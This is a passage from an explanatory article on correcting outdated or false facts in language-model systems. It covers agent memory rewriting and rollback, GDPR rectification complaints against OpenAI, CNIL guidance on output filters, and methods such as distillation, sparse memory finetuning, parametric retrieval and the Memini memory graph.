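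Agents that could choose between keeping and summarizing their records mostly kept them. Turning off summarizing altogether worked at least as well as giving them the choice. Agents with the choice did better than those forced to summarize when they made an update after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but worse when they made one after every eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

These notes contained methods for solving tasks, and a fact such as a chief executive's name may be easier to preserve. But accuracy on questions about conversations also fell, from 78.4% to 48.4%, when Kerestecioglu and colleagues merged similar messages into summaries. HiMem, which stores both notes and the original episodes, scored 80.7% with both, 79.6% with only the episodes and 69.3% with only the notes.

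A system that rewrites notes each time they are used tends to lose detail fastest from the notes users need most, because it rewrites those most often. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364). A frequently used note that began with Berg's name, the date of the appointment and its source could end up recording only that Norvia has new leadership.

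### Which changes should a system make on use?

Retrieving a note provides no new evidence about the world. If an agent answers "Ada Lind" and the user doesn't object, Lind is no more likely to be the chief executive than before. The question shows which notes were useful together, so it can justify changing their links or search ranking, as in REALM. Changing what a note says about Norvia should require a source, such as the press release or a reliable statement from the user. The agent's own earlier answer shouldn't count.

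*Use and Disuse* (2026) treats an agent's record of its actions differently from the knowledge it has extracted. Each time the agent condenses its memory, it recounts its actions in less detail. It can merge or revise extracted knowledge but may not shorten it, which would keep Berg's name and the date from gradually disappearing. But the agent also doesn't reconsider whether extracted knowledge should be kept, so a mistake in the first extraction can last until a later statement revises it.

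To find such a mistake, someone must be able to compare the note with its source. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its notes but leaves the recorded history unchanged, and links its notes to the observations that support them. For Norvia, the original record would include the text of the press release, its date and the date the system received it.

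A memory store that answers the current question correctly may not have kept a fact's source or the order of events, which an auditor would need to trace a bad revision. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) tested six memory systems on 56 short scenarios, some of which brought up an old memory just before new evidence arrived. Overall accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 88.4%, compared with 88.8% for a model that read everything. Most of the systems were better at giving a fact's current and previous values than at identifying its source or the order of events.

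As with weight edits, an opposite change may not restore the original. In the REALM example, weakening a link lowered its weight from 0.5 to 0.26. Then strengthening it with the same confidence raises the weight to 0.70, so the system has to log the old value to restore it. For a text note, the system should save the previous wording, the evidence for the change and the other notes the model could see at the time. Restoring the old wording won't repair later notes that the model wrote while it could see the bad one. It is safer to rebuild the affected notes from the original records, preferably in one pass.

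If the system keeps every record, the archive keeps growing, and the system has to mark old articles naming Lind as superseded or leave them out of ordinary searches. Operators should also test the recovery process before they need it, by deliberately making a false revision, reversing it and checking that the original text has returned. That test would have exposed ZenBrain's broken rollback.

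## How are deployed systems corrected in practice, and can a text correction later move into the weights?

An operator can restore an agent's notes from the original records because the operator controls where the notes are stored. The operator usually can't change the model's weights. Many companies build services on another company's hosted model, and as Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026) note in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, these customers often can't update its weights. They can change the prompt, the documents the system searches and the tools it can use. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can also edit the weights.

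The developer of a hosted model could edit its weights to correct a single fact, but published evidence suggests developers rely on other remedies. Anthropic does not change the weights of a released snapshot and puts notices about newer facts in its chat apps' system prompts. In 2025, after a complaint about a false answer, an OpenAI spokesperson said the answer came from a version of ChatGPT "which has since been enhanced with online search capabilities", according to a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

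### What does a right to correction ask of a model?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company correct inaccurate personal data about them. The company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify such data without delay. The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that test how these rules apply to language models.

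The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date because it couldn't correct the data. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him, including what was correct. OpenAI's privacy policy lets people request corrections, but according to CPO Magazine, it also warns that technical complexity may prevent them.

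The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been accused of a crime, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number of sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about him.

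This is a different problem from replacing Ada Lind with Tom Berg. As Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), the model generates new content in such an answer rather than reproducing a mistake in the training data. There may therefore be no stored false fact for an editor to find. There is also no obvious replacement. For a private person, the best answer is probably that the model has no information, but most editing experiments test whether a model gives a new name or date, not whether it declines to answer.

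Jansen raises the prior legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. France's data protection authority, CNIL, took a broader view in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), writing that a model's output can be personal data regardless of its accuracy if it relates to an identifiable person. CNIL left room for exceptions when a model is built to produce clearly labelled fiction.

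By the time noyb filed the Holmen complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and it no longer told the false story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the false data may still be in the system and that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shares. It adds that nobody can be sure the output is gone for good unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Fine-tuning, the remedy noyb proposes, would leave the same uncertainty, because an edited model can write the new answer to one question and still choose the old one in another format. But noyb is right that web search is a conditional fix, since the story could return if someone uses the same weights without the search tool.

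Neither complaint had produced a decision by autumn 2026, when noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the first as pending and noyb gave the same status for the second. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a record of the first case, shows that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and concluded in September that the case wasn't Austria's alone. By January 2025, a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission had the case. The Irish regulator had also taken over the Holmen case by June 2025.

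### Has a regulator accepted a filter as a correction?

CNIL's 2024 text presented retraining as the way to correct a model and advised developers to consider it whenever the burden wasn't disproportionate. The January 2026 version, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, still describes retraining as the most effective method, but it accepts in principle that developers can filter the system's outputs when retraining would be disproportionate, or as a temporary measure. A company normally has one month to answer a request, or three if the case is complex, and a filter can cover the time until the next training run.

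The developer has to show that the filter is effective and that users can't get around it. CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a list of people who have complained, partly because gaps in a model's answers could reveal who is on the list. Whether a remedy is proportionate depends on its cost and the possible harm. If a public figure asks to be erased from an expensive model, the company may in principle refuse to retrain it. But if an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, the company has to propose a solution. CNIL also mentions false accusations of crime as a harm that can justify an objection.

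A filter is a gate that withholds an answer, and it can make the same mistakes as other gates. A filter that looks for "Ada Lind" in the question will miss "Who ran Norvia before Tom Berg?" One that looks for her name in the answer will catch that question but may also block answers about other people called Ada Lind. A filter also doesn't supply the right answer, so using one on a wrong date of birth is closer to erasure than to rectification, although CNIL lists rectification among the requests that a filter can satisfy.

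Neither CNIL's guidance nor the one settlement the Irish regulator has published on a related request decides the issue in noyb's complaints. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint from someone in the Netherlands who wanted access to their data. OpenAI replied that it had no index linking its training data to particular people, but that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no instance of this person's. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The regulator treated the complaint as resolved after the person didn't respond to its last message. The person hadn't asked OpenAI to correct a false statement, so the case shows what OpenAI offers to do but not whether a filter counts as rectification.

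Corrections are easier when the data are in a document collection that the system searches. CNIL considers it technically possible to honour requests about such a collection, and holds whoever added it responsible for handling them. If a customer had added the old articles about Norvia, a request to correct them would go to the customer, not the model's developer.

CNIL also warns that if the techniques improve, companies may later have to grant requests they can now refuse. It calls unlearning research promising but lists only retraining and filters as the main options for now. A reliable way to edit weights could therefore expand what the law requires of developers. To meet that standard, the method would have to remove a false statement from answers to reworded and indirect questions, not only from the answer to the question in the complaint.

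### A quick fix first, training later

Filtering an answer until the next training run is an example of staged correction, which starts with a quick fix outside the weights and follows it with slower training. Similarly, in complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the neocortex learns from them slowly. The hippocampus replays recent experiences among older ones, so the neocortex can learn from them without overwriting older memories. The theory concerns how new memories become established, so it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that recalling an old memory makes it unstable.

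Its main lesson for engineers is to mix old and new material in training. If a developer trains a model only on "Tom Berg is the chief executive of Norvia", nothing in the training data discourages the model from naming Berg as the head of other companies. Adding questions about those companies to the data discourages that mistake.

In the 2023 Stanford HAI interview, Eric Mitchell described a simple way to move corrections into the weights. The operator first keeps them in a "notebook", such as SERAC's list. Later, the operator copies the model and trains the copy to give the same answers without the notebook that the original gives with it. The copy then replaces the original, and the operator starts a new notebook. This is a form of distillation, training one model to reproduce another's outputs. In designs inspired by biology, such an offline phase is often called "sleep".

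One way to write the training objective is

L(θ) = Σₓ KL( p(· | N(x), x) ‖ q_θ(· | x) ),

where x is a question, N(x) is the correction that the gate retrieves for it, if any, p gives the original system's probabilities for the next token, and q_θ gives the copy's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original system's and is zero when they match. For questions about Norvia's leadership, the original system reads the note and answers "Tom Berg", so the copy learns to do the same without the note. For unrelated questions, the gate should retrieve nothing, so the copy learns to answer as the original model always did. The same objective therefore teaches the correction and protects other answers.

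The result depends on which questions the operator includes. If none covers where Norvia's chief executive went to university, the copy may never learn to name Berg's university. The copy also learns the gate's mistakes. If the gate misses 5% of the questions about corrected facts, 5% of those training examples teach the old answer, and deleting the notebook removes the correct answers. However, the operator can check the answers before training on them, unlike answers sent straight to users. Mitchell presented this as an idea his group was considering and gave no measurements of how much the copy would forget.

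### Training only the entries that matter

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting. Their method needs a model with a memory layer, a large table of learned keys and values that replaces an ordinary feed-forward layer. At each token, the model finds the few keys that best match its current activity and adds a weighted mix of their values to its computation. Training on a new fact could change every value the model reads while processing that fact, but many of those values are also useful for other text.

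The method therefore ranks the entries before changing them. It counts how often the model reads each entry while processing the new fact, and in how many batches of ordinary text it reads the same entry. The score for entry i is

s(i) = (share of reads that go to i) × log( (B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1) ),

where B is the number of ordinary batches and Bᵢ is the number in which the model reads entry i. Only the highest-scoring values are trained, and the rest of the model stays fixed.

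Suppose there are 999 ordinary batches. One entry receives 5% of the reads for the sentence about Berg, but the model also reads it in every ordinary batch, so its score is 0.05 × log(1000/1000) = 0. Another entry receives only 2% of the reads, but the model reads it in just nine ordinary batches, so its score is 0.02 × log(1000/10), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. The method changes the second entry, which few other questions use. ROME's matrix C also steers changes away from directions that ordinary text uses, but this method can leave most entries unchanged.

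After training the model on new facts, the researchers tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions unrelated to those facts. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after low-rank fine-tuning, and 11% with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. This is strong evidence that forgetting depends on which parameters change, not only on how much the model learns.

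An 11% loss would still be serious if each round of training removed another 11% of the remaining score, since five rounds would leave about 56% of the original (0.89⁵ ≈ 0.56). The sparse method also can't be applied directly to a model without a memory layer, which limits its use for systems already deployed.

### Turning documents into adapters

Developers can also turn a document into an adapter before deciding whether to make the correction permanent. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. For each document, a language model writes several rewordings and some questions and answers. The system trains a small low-rank adapter on this material and stores the adapter. When a user asks a question, the system finds the relevant documents, as in ordinary retrieval, but merges their adapters into the model instead of putting their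 text in the prompt.

For Norvia, the press release would become an adapter whose trained weights encode "Tom Berg". The base weights don't change, so removing the adapter leaves the model with everything it knew before. While the adapter is in place, it can change other answers, and when a question needs several documents, their adapters may interfere with one another. The search can still miss the press release or return an old article's adapter.

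If a correction works well as an adapter, the operator can add its matrices to the base weights permanently. The system then no longer needs the search, but without it the change applies to every question. The operator should therefore repeat the locality test, since the earlier results came from a system that could switch the adapter off.

With all these methods, the operator decides when to make a correction permanent. Text is better for facts that will soon change again, such as the name of an interim chief executive who may leave before the next training run. Training makes more sense for stable facts that many users ask about. The operator should keep the text correction until the newly trained model has passed its tests, because removing it earlier could bring back the answer "Ada Lind".

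### Memini: slow learning outside the weights

Pattichis and Dovrolis apply the idea of fast and slow learning to a memory store, without changing the language model. Their system, Memini, stores knowledge as a graph whose nodes are people, things or concepts, with a link between any two that appear together in a document.

Each link has two values. The fast one, f, rises when a new document mentions both nodes, and it determines how easily a search can follow the link. The slow one, s, is hidden from the search and changes only through its connection to f:

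df/dt = −f/τ_f + C(s − f) + I

ds/dt = −s/τ_s + C(f − s).

I is 1 when a document mentions both nodes and 0 otherwise. The time constants τ_f and τ_s set how quickly each value fades, and C sets how strongly each pulls on the other. Pattichis and Dovrolis used τ_f = 2, τ_s = 10 and C = 0.2, with one step per document. At each step, the equations then become

new f = 0.3f + 0.2s + I

new s = 0.2f + 0.7s.

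After a single mention of the pair, the fast value f is 1 and the slow value s is 0. If none of the next five documents mentions the pair, f falls to 0.04. After mentions in three consecutive documents, f is 1.43 and s is 0.40, and after five more documents without a mention, f is still 0.10. The decline is slower because s feeds back into f, which would otherwise be only about 0.003 by then.

Pattichis and Dovrolis found the same pattern in a small test with 13 Wikipedia articles about COVID-19, each in its version from the relevant point in the pandemic. They tracked links between 20 terms. Pairs that the articles mentioned repeatedly and then stopped mentioning had an average final strength of 0.104 with both values and 0.003 with only the fast one. Pairs with only one or two early mentions averaged 0.026 with both values. The test shows that the equations work as intended, but it included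 no questions, so it provides no evidence that Memini improves answers.

Memini's equations can also let an old association return after a correction, without any new evidence. Suppose a long series of documents has mentioned Ada Lind with Norvia, so that their link has settled at f = 1.76 and s = 1.18. The next document names only Berg with Norvia, which puts Berg's link at 1.00 and lowers Lind's to 0.76. If the document after that mentions neither of them, Berg's link falls to 0.30 and Lind's to 0.46, so the old association is stronger again, much as an extinguished fear can return with time. Three consecutive documents about Berg would keep his link ahead.

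The press release may not give Berg even a temporary lead, because it probably mentions that he is replacing Ada Lind, which would strengthen Lind's link to Norvia too. Memini's links have no labels, so the graph can't distinguish "runs" from "used to run", and nothing in a document can directly weaken a link. The language model might still work out the right answer from the passages that the search returns. But how often documents repeat an association is a poor guide to whether it is still true. An important correction, such as a notice that a helpline has closed, may appear only once, and it shouldn't fade because nobody repeats it.

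Memini doesn't change its links when it answers a question, unlike agents that rewrite their notes after each use. Asking about Lind many times therefore can't strengthen the old association, but adding more old articles about her can.

### Can editing ever be a systematic remedy?

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue against relying on model editing to fix factual errors in general, though they accept that it can help researchers explain how models work. They also warn that editing encourages people to trust language models as sources of facts. They prefer approaches with clearer aims, such as retrieval, which separates factual memory from the ability to use language, and attribution, which links generated statements to identifiable sources.

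The title of Pinter and Elhadad's paper suggests there are too many errors to fix one by one. Editing researchers have since greatly increased the number of corrections a model can hold, but someone still has to notice each error and supply the right answer. Mitchell acknowledged this problem in the Stanford HAI interview, which appeared before the paper. He expected that maintainers of a widely used model might have to process hundreds or thousands of updates a day, many of them from user reports. His group was trying to train a model to detect when incoming text contradicts what it has learned, and eventually wanted to build a system that reads the news each day and updates itself.

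Such a system could learn about Tom Berg from the press release. It couldn't have prevented the false story about Holmen, because ChatGPT generated that story itself and there was no news report to read. Editing the model's answer about Holmen wouldn't stop it from inventing a crime for another private citizen. To prevent that, a developer would need to change how the model answers when it has no information about a person. CNIL's preference for general rules over a list of complainants addresses the same problem.

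Pinter and Elhadad's case for retrieval is strong for errors that someone has already identified. An operator with a verified list of corrections can let the system search it and cite the source, while writing the list into the weights discards the source. Editing the weights is still useful when a model has to work without a document store, or when traffic is heavy enough that retrieval's extra computation per question matters.

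Mitchell's case for editing is more modest than the position Pinter and Elhadad reject. He said developers invest heavily in large models and want to extend their useful life, and he acknowledged that edits can conflict and that edited models often miss the consequences of a new fact. An edit meant to keep a model usable until it is replaced doesn't have to last forever or fix errors nobody has found, but it still has to be better than a note in the prompt for the same few months, and a note is much easier to withdraw.
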